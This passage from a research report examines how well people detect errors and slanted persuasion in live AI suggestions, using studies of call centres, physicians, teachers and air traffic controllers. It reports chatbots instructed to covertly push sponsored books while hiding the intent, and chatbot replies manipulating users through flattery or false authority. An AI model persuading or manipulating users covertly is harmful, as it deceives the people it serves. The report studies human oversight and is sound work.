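Refreshing people's knowledge does little to help them notice errors. In a 1991 study by Reder and Kusbit, people answered questions faster and more accurately after studying the relevant facts. But their illusion rate was 31%, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied, and the researchers found no particular benefit for detecting distortions. An agent who has just reviewed the price list may therefore answer callers better without becoming much better at noticing a wrong price in an AI suggestion.

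Ease of reading also affects whether people notice errors. In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Song and Schwarz found that people noticed more distortions in questions when the font was hard to read, but did worse on questions without distortions. Most designers of live assists would want an easy-to-read font, since users have only seconds to read a suggestion.

### Recommendations with a hidden motive

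A slanted recommendation may contain no errors. To detect the slant, a reader has to notice which options the system praises and suspect that something other than their quality explains the praise.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

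| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

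After choosing a book, participants said whether they had sensed any bias. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those products that were sponsored. Participants who had sensed no bias scored zero. Someone who named five books, four of them sponsored, would score 80%. Someone who named one sponsored book and missed several others would score 100%. The score is therefore not the share of people who noticed the persuasion, and it does not show how many of the promoted books they recognised.

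Salvi and colleagues also report the two parts of the score separately. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding its intent, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying these gives the score of 17.9%. When it hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and on average 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored. Most of the failures came from not noticing bias, since people who did suspect it were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

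Even the 14.6% may overstate how many participants noticed the persuasion. Dividing the scores in the table by the corresponding accuracy suggests that 10–12% of people reported bias when the system merely put sponsored books first, and their guesses about which books were sponsored were close to chance. Hidden persuasion therefore raised reports of bias by only a few percentage points over simple placement.

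Hiding the intent also made the persuasion less effective. Participants chose a sponsored book 41% of the time instead of 61%, though that is still about twice the 20% expected by chance. Somebody who wanted to slant live AI assistance would also have to choose between strong persuasion that more users notice and weaker persuasion that most miss.

Telephone agents could be better or worse than shoppers at noticing bias. The survey asked shoppers directly about bias, while an agent would have to become suspicious without being asked. But each shopper had only one session, and an agent who takes 40 calls a day might notice that the tool keeps recommending the same tariff to very different customers.

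Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found people more perceptive. They showed 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. Participants readily flagged pretended authority, sexualised role-play, intrusions on privacy, overconfidence and apparent commercial motives. They more often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their judgment.

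The neutral reply probably explains much of the difference, since it showed participants what an unslanted answer looked like. Salvi's shoppers saw only one version, as a user of a live assist would. Some participants who recognised a manipulative reply preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. An agent may likewise notice that a suggestion is slanted but use it anyway because it is convenient.

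### Experts checking advice and drafts

Experts may do better in their own field, where they can compare the output with what they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of this in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

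About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The gap was larger for first-choice diagnoses, which were right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

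These averages cover all six cases, including three on which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three cases, the adjusted loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better with no advice than with partly wrong advice. It also measured the quality of their reasoning, not how many planted errors they recognised.

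Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring whether reviewers recognise errors. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed all four errors.

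The physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited 35–45% of the time, and at least 65% of them missed each error. So for every erroneous draft, at least a fifth of the physicians changed the wording but left the error in. An employer who counts edits as evidence of review would treat these drafts as checked, even though the edits had made them no safer. The same could happen in a call centre whose software records how often agents reword a suggestion.

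The misspelled medicine is the most surprising miss, because a reader can see the error without weighing medical evidence. The physicians may have read the name they expected, much as shadowers say the correct word in place of a damaged one. To catch the error about the diabetic emergency, they had to notice that the draft had left out a diagnosis, and only five of the 20 did.

Clinicians seem less willing to accept AI drafts when answering their own patients than in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trial deployments clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But frequent editing does not show that they catch the dangerous errors, as the results from Biro's physicians made clear. Clinicians can also ignore a draft and write their own reply, which is harder to do with a caller waiting.

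### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, directly measured how often people follow wrong advice. They used seven reasoning questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10.

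Participants could consult a chatbot on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. In the first of three studies, 359 people took part in a laboratory, about a third of them without a chatbot. The rest consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

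Press reports put the share of wrong answers that people accepted at either 80% or 73%. Both figures come from the paper. The 80% is from the first study, while the 73.2% pools all three studies and an extra online sample, so it includes people who answered under a time limit or received money and feedback. Both figures count only questions on which participants consulted the chatbot. Across all of the first study's questions where a wrong answer was available from the chatbot, including those where participants did not consult it, they followed the wrong answer about 42% of the time.

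Even the 42% overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. Participants with no chatbot answered only 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one scored 31.5% when it was set to be wrong and 71.0% when it was set to be right. Access to a faulty chatbot therefore lowered their scores by about 14 percentage points, far less than the 80% suggests. Averaged over both kinds of question, they scored about 51%, slightly better than people without one, although the chatbot was wrong half the time.

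For a review, however, it matters little whether someone accepts a wrong answer out of trust or because they would have made the same mistake, since either way they do not stop it. Errors that match the user's own intuition may be the hardest to catch because nothing about them feels wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

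### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second study, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than people with unlimited time did (72.3% versus 74.6%). But the limit made people worse at reasoning in general. On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, regular users answered 12.1% correctly with the limit and 20.4% without it.

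The pooled analysis explains how this can happen by separating participants who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one from those who rejected it but still answered wrongly. Time pressure reduced the first outcome by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and raised the second by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Some participants in the second group may have run out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer. Similarly, a live speaker might sense that a suggested fee is wrong, discard it and then say another wrong fee. Speakers can avoid this by offering to check the fee, an option the participants did not have.

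The third study tested whether people would do better with a reason to check. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

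People can therefore check more than they usually do, at least when they have time. Participants still followed nearly three-fifths of the wrong answers, even though money was at stake and they could see that the chatbot was often wrong. The study introduced payments and feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. Employers can pay for accuracy, but a telephone agent rarely learns within seconds that a suggestion was wrong, and may never find out.

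Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) set experts a shorter time limit in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathologists and other trained staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI system that was quite inaccurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a limit of ten seconds each.

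The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if an expert working alone had been on the right side of a 25% threshold, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert then moved to the wrong side too. If the true share of tumour cells was 30%, for example, an expert might first say 28%, see an AI estimate of 15% and then say 20%. The threshold matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour cells to be reliable.

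This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Of these, 19 had the time limit and 19 did not, so time pressure did not make such cases more frequent. But the errors in these cases were larger with the limit. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it.

The 7% is not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%. Rosbach's team divided by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, while Shaw and Nave divided by the wrong answers that people had asked to see. Rosbach's stricter count better isolates the harm that the AI did to sound judgments, though some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look without any AI. The difference between 27.8 and 19.4 points rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance.

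Stronger evidence of a change under time pressure comes from how far experts moved towards the AI's estimate. If B is an expert's estimate alone, P the AI's estimate and A the expert's estimate after seeing it, then:

weight given to the AI = |A − B| ÷ (|A − P| + |A − B|)

An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after the AI proposes 40% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Across all the images, the average weight rose from 0.49 without the time limit to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase. When hurried, the experts relied slightly more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. This helped when it was right, and their estimates were more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

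Earlier studies of time pressure also disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. In any case, ten seconds is a long time in conversation, enough to say about 25 words, and an expert looking at a tissue image has no caller to listen to. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of AI support for physicians have used written cases. In that study, the suggestions instead arrived while the physician was still questioning the patient, and it too found a sign of overreliance.

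### When people trust the machine

Rosbach and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person adopts wrong output, and in an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An agent makes a commission error by repeating a wrong exit fee, and an omission error by never mentioning a two-year contract because the tool left it out. In the second case, there is no false sentence for the agent to react to.

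Reviewers are more likely to miss errors and hidden persuasion when an AI system has a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

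Experience clearly helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The ten correct suggestions may have contributed to these errors, although the experiment had no group that didn't see them. Users of a live assist would typically see hundreds of sound suggestions before the first serious error.

Trust also depends on the content of the AI's output. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned the score. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from an objective rating of the work.

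When the score was too harsh, teachers left a 22% larger gap uncorrected if they thought an AI had given it. When the score was too lenient, this belief made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when it was harsh, which statistically explained over half of the effect.

Only the label differed between the two groups, so the experiment gives unusually clear evidence that people can defer to a machine because it is a machine, though it also shows that they do not always do so. If the pattern holds for other kinds of advice, an agent may be more willing to question a tool when it suggests a surprisingly generous refund than when it refuses a refund the customer is due. The employer would then catch more errors that cost it money than errors that cost its customers money.

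Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. An employer might well choose people like these to work with a new AI tool, but being comfortable with software evidently doesn't make someone good at questioning its output.

### Tools that are seldom wrong

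In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when automation fails while its user is busy. Forty people operated a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for malfunctions and missed some of them. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

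Participants were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures efficiently in both cases. They evidently could notice them, but seem to have stopped looking when they had other work and the routine's reliability never changed. Both conditions also apply to a live assist, because its user is busy with a caller and its quality seldom changes noticeably from one hour to the next.

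The simulator's users had to notice problems the machine had missed, whereas a live assist's user has to notice errors in the machine's output. Noticing these errors may be easier because the user speaks the wrong words aloud, but the Moses illusion suggests that this advantage is small.

Apart from any effect of trust, people may miss errors in AI advice because the errors are rare, just as they miss rare targets in the image searches described earlier. If so, most of the experiments above overstate how well people would catch errors at work. The planted errors made up 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the later suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists and half of the advice from Shaw and Nave's chatbot, and a tool that was wrong so often would not stay in use for long.

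Biro and colleagues wrote that complacency grows with reliability, and that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error. They did not test this by varying the number of errors, so it remains an interpretation.

A sensible person might stop checking when errors are rare, because each error caught then takes much more time. Suppose a careful check takes five seconds and always catches an error. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, the agent spends 50 seconds on checks for each error caught. At one in 100, the time rises to more than eight minutes, and at one in 1,000, to nearly an hour and a half. Callers wait during these checks, nearly all of which are of correct suggestions. Few employers would want agents to spend that long to catch a trivial error, but many would to catch a wrong dose of medicine. The agent has to decide whether to check before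 knowing which kind of error it might be.

An attacker can choose a tool that people have learned to trust and replace just one sentence of its output with a false one.

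## Field evidence from call centres, emergency lines and radio control

Most of the experiments described so far took place in laboratories or simulations, where people knew they were being studied. A more direct test would put false suggestions into a working call centre's AI tool without telling staff, and count how many they said or sent. Nobody seems to have published such a test, perhaps because it would risk misleading real customers. Field studies do show how often workers use live suggestions and whether they act on correct alerts, and recordings from air traffic control show how often listeners correct spoken mistakes.

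### How a suggestion reaches the agent

On a telephone call, speech recognition software first has to transcribe the customer's words, a step that text chat doesn't need. A language model then uses the transcript and the customer's records to draft a reply, which the agent can use, change or ignore. Mistakes can carry over from one stage to the next. If the software transcribes an account number wrongly, the model can write a fluent, polite reply about somebody else's account.

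Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 staff at a power company's call centre in China, where an assistant transcribed calls and filled in forms. One agent put the delay at about a second. Several relied on the transcript for addresses and identity numbers when customers spoke quickly. But the assistant often failed with strong accents and with Cantonese, confused words that sound alike and showed telephone numbers in pieces. On calls of more than 30 minutes, it sometimes stopped after the first 10 or 15 minutes.

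The staff said they had to correct or delete much of what the assistant put into the forms. A team leader expected many errors if people accepted its defaults without checking, and found that editing a draft could take longer than typing a new one. These remarks about written records suggest that people will check a draft when they know what it should contain and can still change it. They are weaker evidence about replies that an agent has to read out while the customer waits.

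The assistant also labelled customers' emotions, but it seemed to base the labels on volume, and most agents ignored them because they could judge a customer's mood better by listening. When one agent's headset failed, the agent could still speak but could not hear, so the agent read the customer's words from the transcript and answered as usual. This saved the call, but the agent could not check the transcript against what the customer had said.

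### Using and editing suggestions at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of live suggestions, in text chats on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Taobao's owner, Alibaba, built an assistant that showed agents two lines of text near the start of a chat. One identified the customer's problem, such as a delayed exchange, and the other proposed a next step, such as speeding it up. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or write their own reply. Nothing the assistant wrote reached a customer unless an agent sent it, so the agents were gates in Baum and Laux's sense.

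The experiment ran for four weeks in early 2024 and included 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random. These agents used its suggestions in 21.5% of their chats. They sent the text unchanged in 17.1% and edited it in 4.4%, so they sent about four in five of the suggestions they used word for word. Over time, they sent more suggestions unchanged, while the share they edited stayed about the same. About 18% of these agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

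Agents who leave most suggestions unused may not be choosing carefully. Ni and colleagues used keywords to identify the type of problem each suggestion addressed, such as a refund or a repair, and compared it with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not.

This is the closest thing to a field measurement of how well agents filter live suggestions, and the difference is small. If declining a suggestion counts as flagging it, the agents' sensitivity (d′) is about 0.13 by the formula given earlier, where zero means they could not tell matched from mismatched suggestions. The published rates also imply that roughly a third of all suggestions were mismatched, and still about three in ten of those that agents used.

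A mismatch was not necessarily an error. The researchers counted any suggestion they could not classify as a mismatch, along with general offers of help unless it was the customer's first contact. Other mismatched suggestions may have been right when they appeared, before the customer raised something else. These cases could make agents look less selective than they were. An error could also have been counted as a match if an agent accepted a wrong diagnosis and recorded it as the customer's problem. Agents also declined suggestions for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so the 0.13 does not measure how well they would catch a false statement.

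Agents whose customers had rated them highest before the experiment used suggestions in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the lowest-rated fifth. But both groups were only slightly less likely to use a mismatched suggestion than a matching one, by 4.2 percentage points for the highest-rated agents and 3.4 points for the lowest-rated. The highest-rated agents were more sceptical of the assistant in general but hardly better at choosing between its suggestions, so they would send customers fewer bad suggestions mainly because they used fewer overall.

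Based on a later staff survey, Ni and colleagues suggest that high performers often verified suggestions before using them. Agents' decision times give little evidence of this. The highest-rated fifth of agents took an average of 6.4 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion and the lowest-rated fifth took 7.7 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either is enough time to read two lines but leaves little time to look through a customer's orders. Agents also had an average of 2.7 chats open when each new one began.

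In the same survey, 67% of 834 agents said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, and 52% when a complex case required them to review the customer's history. Only 9% said they did so when work was light. If these answers are right, agents relied on the tool most when checking it would have been hardest. But the chat records show slightly less use when agents had more chats open, so the survey answers may not reflect their habits well.

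### Why average quality says little about rare errors

On average, agents who had the assistant identified problems about 8% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, normally about 38%, did not change.

Results varied widely between agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the highest-rated agents' routines, since those agents spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly. Part of the pattern may have occurred without the AI, because agents with very high or low ratings in one month tend to move closer to the average in the next. The regressions, as tabulated, include no separate trend for each fifth that would remove this effect.

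Even a reliable rise in the average rating would be weak evidence about rare bad suggestions. Suppose one chat in 1,000 ended with a seriously wrong answer, and the customer gave the agent one star instead of five. The average rating would fall by 0.004 points, a tenth of the measured gain and too little for even this experiment to detect. But agents with the assistant handled about 540,000 chats, so about 540 customers would have received a seriously wrong answer.

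That calculation assumes that customers know when an answer is wrong. A customer who is politely quoted a false exit fee may give five stars and discover the mistake months after the three-day period. Only about 15% of customers left a rating. To find the errors, the company would have to check agents' messages against the customer's order and the rules that applied to it.

### Supervising an AI that talks to customers

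In August 2024, Alibaba tested a different arrangement, in which the AI talked directly to customers about some standard problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 647 workers. Those in the treatment group supervised the AI's chats and could take over, while still handling other customers themselves. The AI kept talking unless a worker stopped it, and did not need approval before sending each message.

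Workers took over 7,195 (65%) of the 11,069 chats that the AI began. Monitoring software prompted 81% of these takeovers, either because a problem was beyond the AI or because the customer seemed frustrated. Workers stepped in on their own initiative in the other 19%. They might have done so more often if the software had not acted first, but the arrangement clearly did not rely only on workers noticing problems themselves.

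The results varied with the reason for the takeover. When workers took over after a technical problem, customers' ratings were about the same as in similar chats that a person had handled throughout. When they took over after signs of frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem was six percentage points higher. When they took over unprompted, ratings were 0.52 points lower.

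Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to timing. The software tended to flag frustration late in a chat, and the workers who then took over replied more slowly, wrote less and looked less actively for a solution. Earlier takeovers may well work better, but the comparison exaggerates the harm of late ones, because every customer in the frustrated group had become upset, while many in the matched chats presumably had not.

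Supervisors also had a financial incentive to focus on chats other than the AI's. Alibaba paid by volume alone for chats that the AI could handle, but by both volume and quality for other chats. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, and the researchers concluded that workers had shifted attention to the customers they were serving themselves. This left them with less attention for checking the AI.

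### Correct alerts that dispatchers did not act on

A worker can also fail by disregarding good advice. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Software analysed calls and estimated every second the likelihood that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen or kept it hidden. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

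The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests, all of which had triggered the software. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct warning on the screen.

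The trial leaves open whether the alerts helped. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from two points worse to seven points better. They also show that dispatchers did not always act on a correct alert.

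False alarms probably explain much of this. Of the 2,581 alerts shown to dispatchers, 82% did not correspond to a confirmed cardiac arrest. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* A dispatcher could compare an alert with what the caller was saying, but could not see which words had triggered it.

A dispatcher who doubted each alert would usually have been right, but being right most of the time may have been the wrong aim. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased urgent dispatches by 2.7%. Many emergency services might accept this increase to reach more people whose hearts had stopped, but a dispatcher who judges one call at a time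 cannot easily weigh the extra dispatches against the extra arrests recognised.

An employer cannot take a low acceptance rate for live assists as proof of careful review, because workers may reject output out of general distrust. To tell the difference, the employer needs to know whether workers reject wrong output more often than right output.

### Catching wrong readbacks on the radio

The best field measurements of live checking come from air traffic control. When a controller tells a pilot to change height, direction, speed or radio frequency, the pilot normally repeats the instruction. The controller listens to this "readback" and is supposed to correct any mistake before the pilot acts on it.

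For *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996), a former controller and two pilots analysed 48 hours of recordings from eight US facilities that guide aircraft towards and away from airports. Pilots read back 81 of 9,409 instructions incorrectly, and controllers left 32 of these errors uncorrected. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) had earlier reported that controllers at airport towers left a similar share uncorrected. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covered aircraft between airports, but its sample contained only nine incorrect readbacks.

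| Recordings | Wrong readbacks | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Airport towers (Cardosi) | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Airport approaches and departures (Cardosi and colleagues) | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Flights between airports (Lennertz and colleagues) | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Across the three samples, controllers corrected 68 of 109 wrong readbacks, or 62%. Most of these errors come from the 1996 recordings, and pilots have since given full readbacks more often. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that they did so for more than 82% of messages in 2004, up from 60% in the 1996 study. This gives controllers more to check, but does not show that they now catch a larger share of the mistakes they hear. Controllers may also notice a mistake but leave it uncorrected because they judge it harmless.

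Controllers missed some types of error more often than others. In the 1996 recordings, they failed to correct 3 of 14 wrong altitudes, 5 of 21 wrong frequencies and 16 of 29 wrong headings (the compass directions in which pilots are to fly). Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more easily because they often assign the same ones. If so, errors are easier to notice when the correct answers are familiar. A call-centre agent might likewise notice a wrong standard charge sooner than a wrong figure in one customer's bill.

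One of the missed errors resembles the Moses illusion. A controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 310 and reduce speed to 210. The pilot swapped the numbers, reading back a heading of 210 and a speed of 310, and the controller did not correct the error. A listener who checked for familiar numbers would have heard both numbers.

Controllers and pilots also often failed to correct mismatched call signs, the names that identify each aircraft on the radio. In the approach recordings, pilots answered with a different call sign from the controller's 79 times, and 53% of these mismatches went uncorrected. The tower study found almost the same share. Many did no harm, because controllers also recognise aircraft by their position and the pilot's voice. But call signs are meant to stop the wrong aircraft from following an instruction. That safeguard failed at least once in the tower recordings,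 when a pilot accepted a landing clearance meant for another flight of the same airline.

### Comparing controllers with people who voice AI output

Controllers have several advantages over someone who repeats AI output aloud. They have just given the instruction, so they know what the readback should be. They are not speaking on the radio while they listen, the messages follow a standard form, and correcting a pilot is a normal part of the job. They can also correct a mistake after the pilot has said it but before the pilot has done much to act on it. A person repeating words from an earpiece to a customer has to catch a mistake before saying it, often without knowing the right answer.

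Controllers left nearly four in ten wrong readbacks uncorrected. Cardosi writes that catching them is difficult, particularly for controllers who have other duties at the same time. Mistakes were also rare. In the approach recordings, a controller gave about 196 instructions an hour and heard a wrong readback about once every 36 minutes. If trained listeners who know the right answer miss such a large share of errors, users of live assists probably wouldn't catch a larger share of the plausible errors in their tools' output.

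In some ways, controllers have a harder task than workers who review AI output. Controllers have to plan the next instruction while they listen, and radio speech can be fast and unclear. A worker can reread a short suggestion on a screen. Some errors in AI output, such as a sentence about the wrong subject, are also easier to notice than one wrong digit in a heading.

Radio control owes its safety more to the rarity of mistakes than to the controllers' ability to catch them. Fewer than 1% of the approach instructions led to a wrong readback, and only about one in 300 led to one that the controller left uncorrected. If 5% of a tool's suggestions were wrong and its user caught 60% of those, as the controllers did, about one suggestion in 50 would be wrong and go uncaught.

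Readback figures leave out the kind of error that most resembles a bad AI suggestion, in which the controller gives the wrong instruction and the pilot repeats it perfectly. Comparing the two versions does not expose the error, so somebody has to notice that the instruction itself makes no sense. In one case from the 1996 recordings, a controller gave flight 51 a speed limit meant for flight 1751 of the same airline. The pilot asked whether it was for flight 51, and the controller then gave the instruction to the right aircraft.

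## Changes that give the speaker a better chance to check

A person voicing AI output can miss an error, notice it but accept it, or reject it too late to avoid saying it. Most remedies help with only one or two of these failures, and nearly all slow the conversation or cost money. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on people who were reading or typing, but few on people who were speaking.

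### Buying time

Broadcasters can stop words after somebody has said them by transmitting a live programme several seconds late. A producer who hears something unacceptable presses a button to cut it before it goes out. The delay is mainly useful for stopping words, but it also lets somebody judge them by their sound, which was the best clue that the KTVU names were false. At 150 words a minute, a seven-second delay holds back about 17 words, more than enough for four names. Somebody in the control room would still have needed to be listening for mistakes and to have the authority to cut off the anchor.

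On a telephone call, the same delay would make the customer wait an extra seven seconds for every reply. The user therefore has to check the output before speaking. Interpreting students coped well with a three-second wait for a number, but three seconds is too short to read and consider a full sentence.

A tool can show the whole suggestion before the user begins speaking, which helps with noticing and judging because the user sees how the sentence ends. But people read slowly when they are also trying to look attentive. *ChatAR* (Fujimoto, 2025) describes a headset that picks out keywords in a conversation and displays related news and facts over the other person's face. In one experiment, 16 students each read a text of about 130 Japanese characters while sitting opposite a partner. They took 24 seconds on average with ChatAR's moving text and 22 seconds with a fixed window. An English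 text of similar length would have perhaps 35 to 50 words, which take 8 to 12 seconds to read silently at normal speed. The comparison between languages is rough, but the students didn't have to follow what their partner was saying, as they would in a real conversation.

Users can also pause the conversation by saying something like "Let me check that for you". This gives them time to judge a doubtful suggestion, but only if they notice that it is doubtful. A tool could instead impose a pause on every suggestion. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions, which come from fields such as medicine and aviation that use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Even an extra click can slow people down at a critical point and make them rely less on AI, as *Measuring and mitigating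 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. But the obstacles that work best also tend to frustrate users, and an agent whose manager counts calls has a reason to click through them.

Giving people more time may not change their habits immediately. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, with AI advice on some of them. In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a visible timer. After they had worked with the timer, their behaviour changed little when it disappeared. Agents who are used to answering quickly may also need practice before they use extra time to check.

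### Short cues in place of scripts

LlamaPIE, the earpiece assistant that Chen and colleagues built, avoids long reading times by whispering only one to three words. It uses two language models. The smaller one follows a running transcript that marks each half-second of silence, and at each mark it predicts whether the wearer needs help. If so, the larger model makes its own prediction and either writes a cue or stays silent. Both models also receive the earlier cues, because without these they tended to repeat the same help.

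On recordings of 100 mock job interviews, the smaller model called for a cue 222 times in 1,324 turns, and the larger model produced 101 cues, filtering out more than half of the requests. But the larger model only checks whether the wearer needs a cue and doesn't check whether the cue is true.

Chen and colleagues' 15 participants answered questions about a passage in conversation without help, with whispers, and while looking things up with the chatbot GPT-4o. They answered about as accurately with whispers (87%) as with the chatbot (89%). On average, they began to answer 3.3 seconds after a question without help, 4.9 seconds with whispers, and 13.4 seconds with the chatbot's web page. They also found whispers less disruptive than the chatbot, rating them 2.4 and 4.7 respectively on a five-point scale of disruption.

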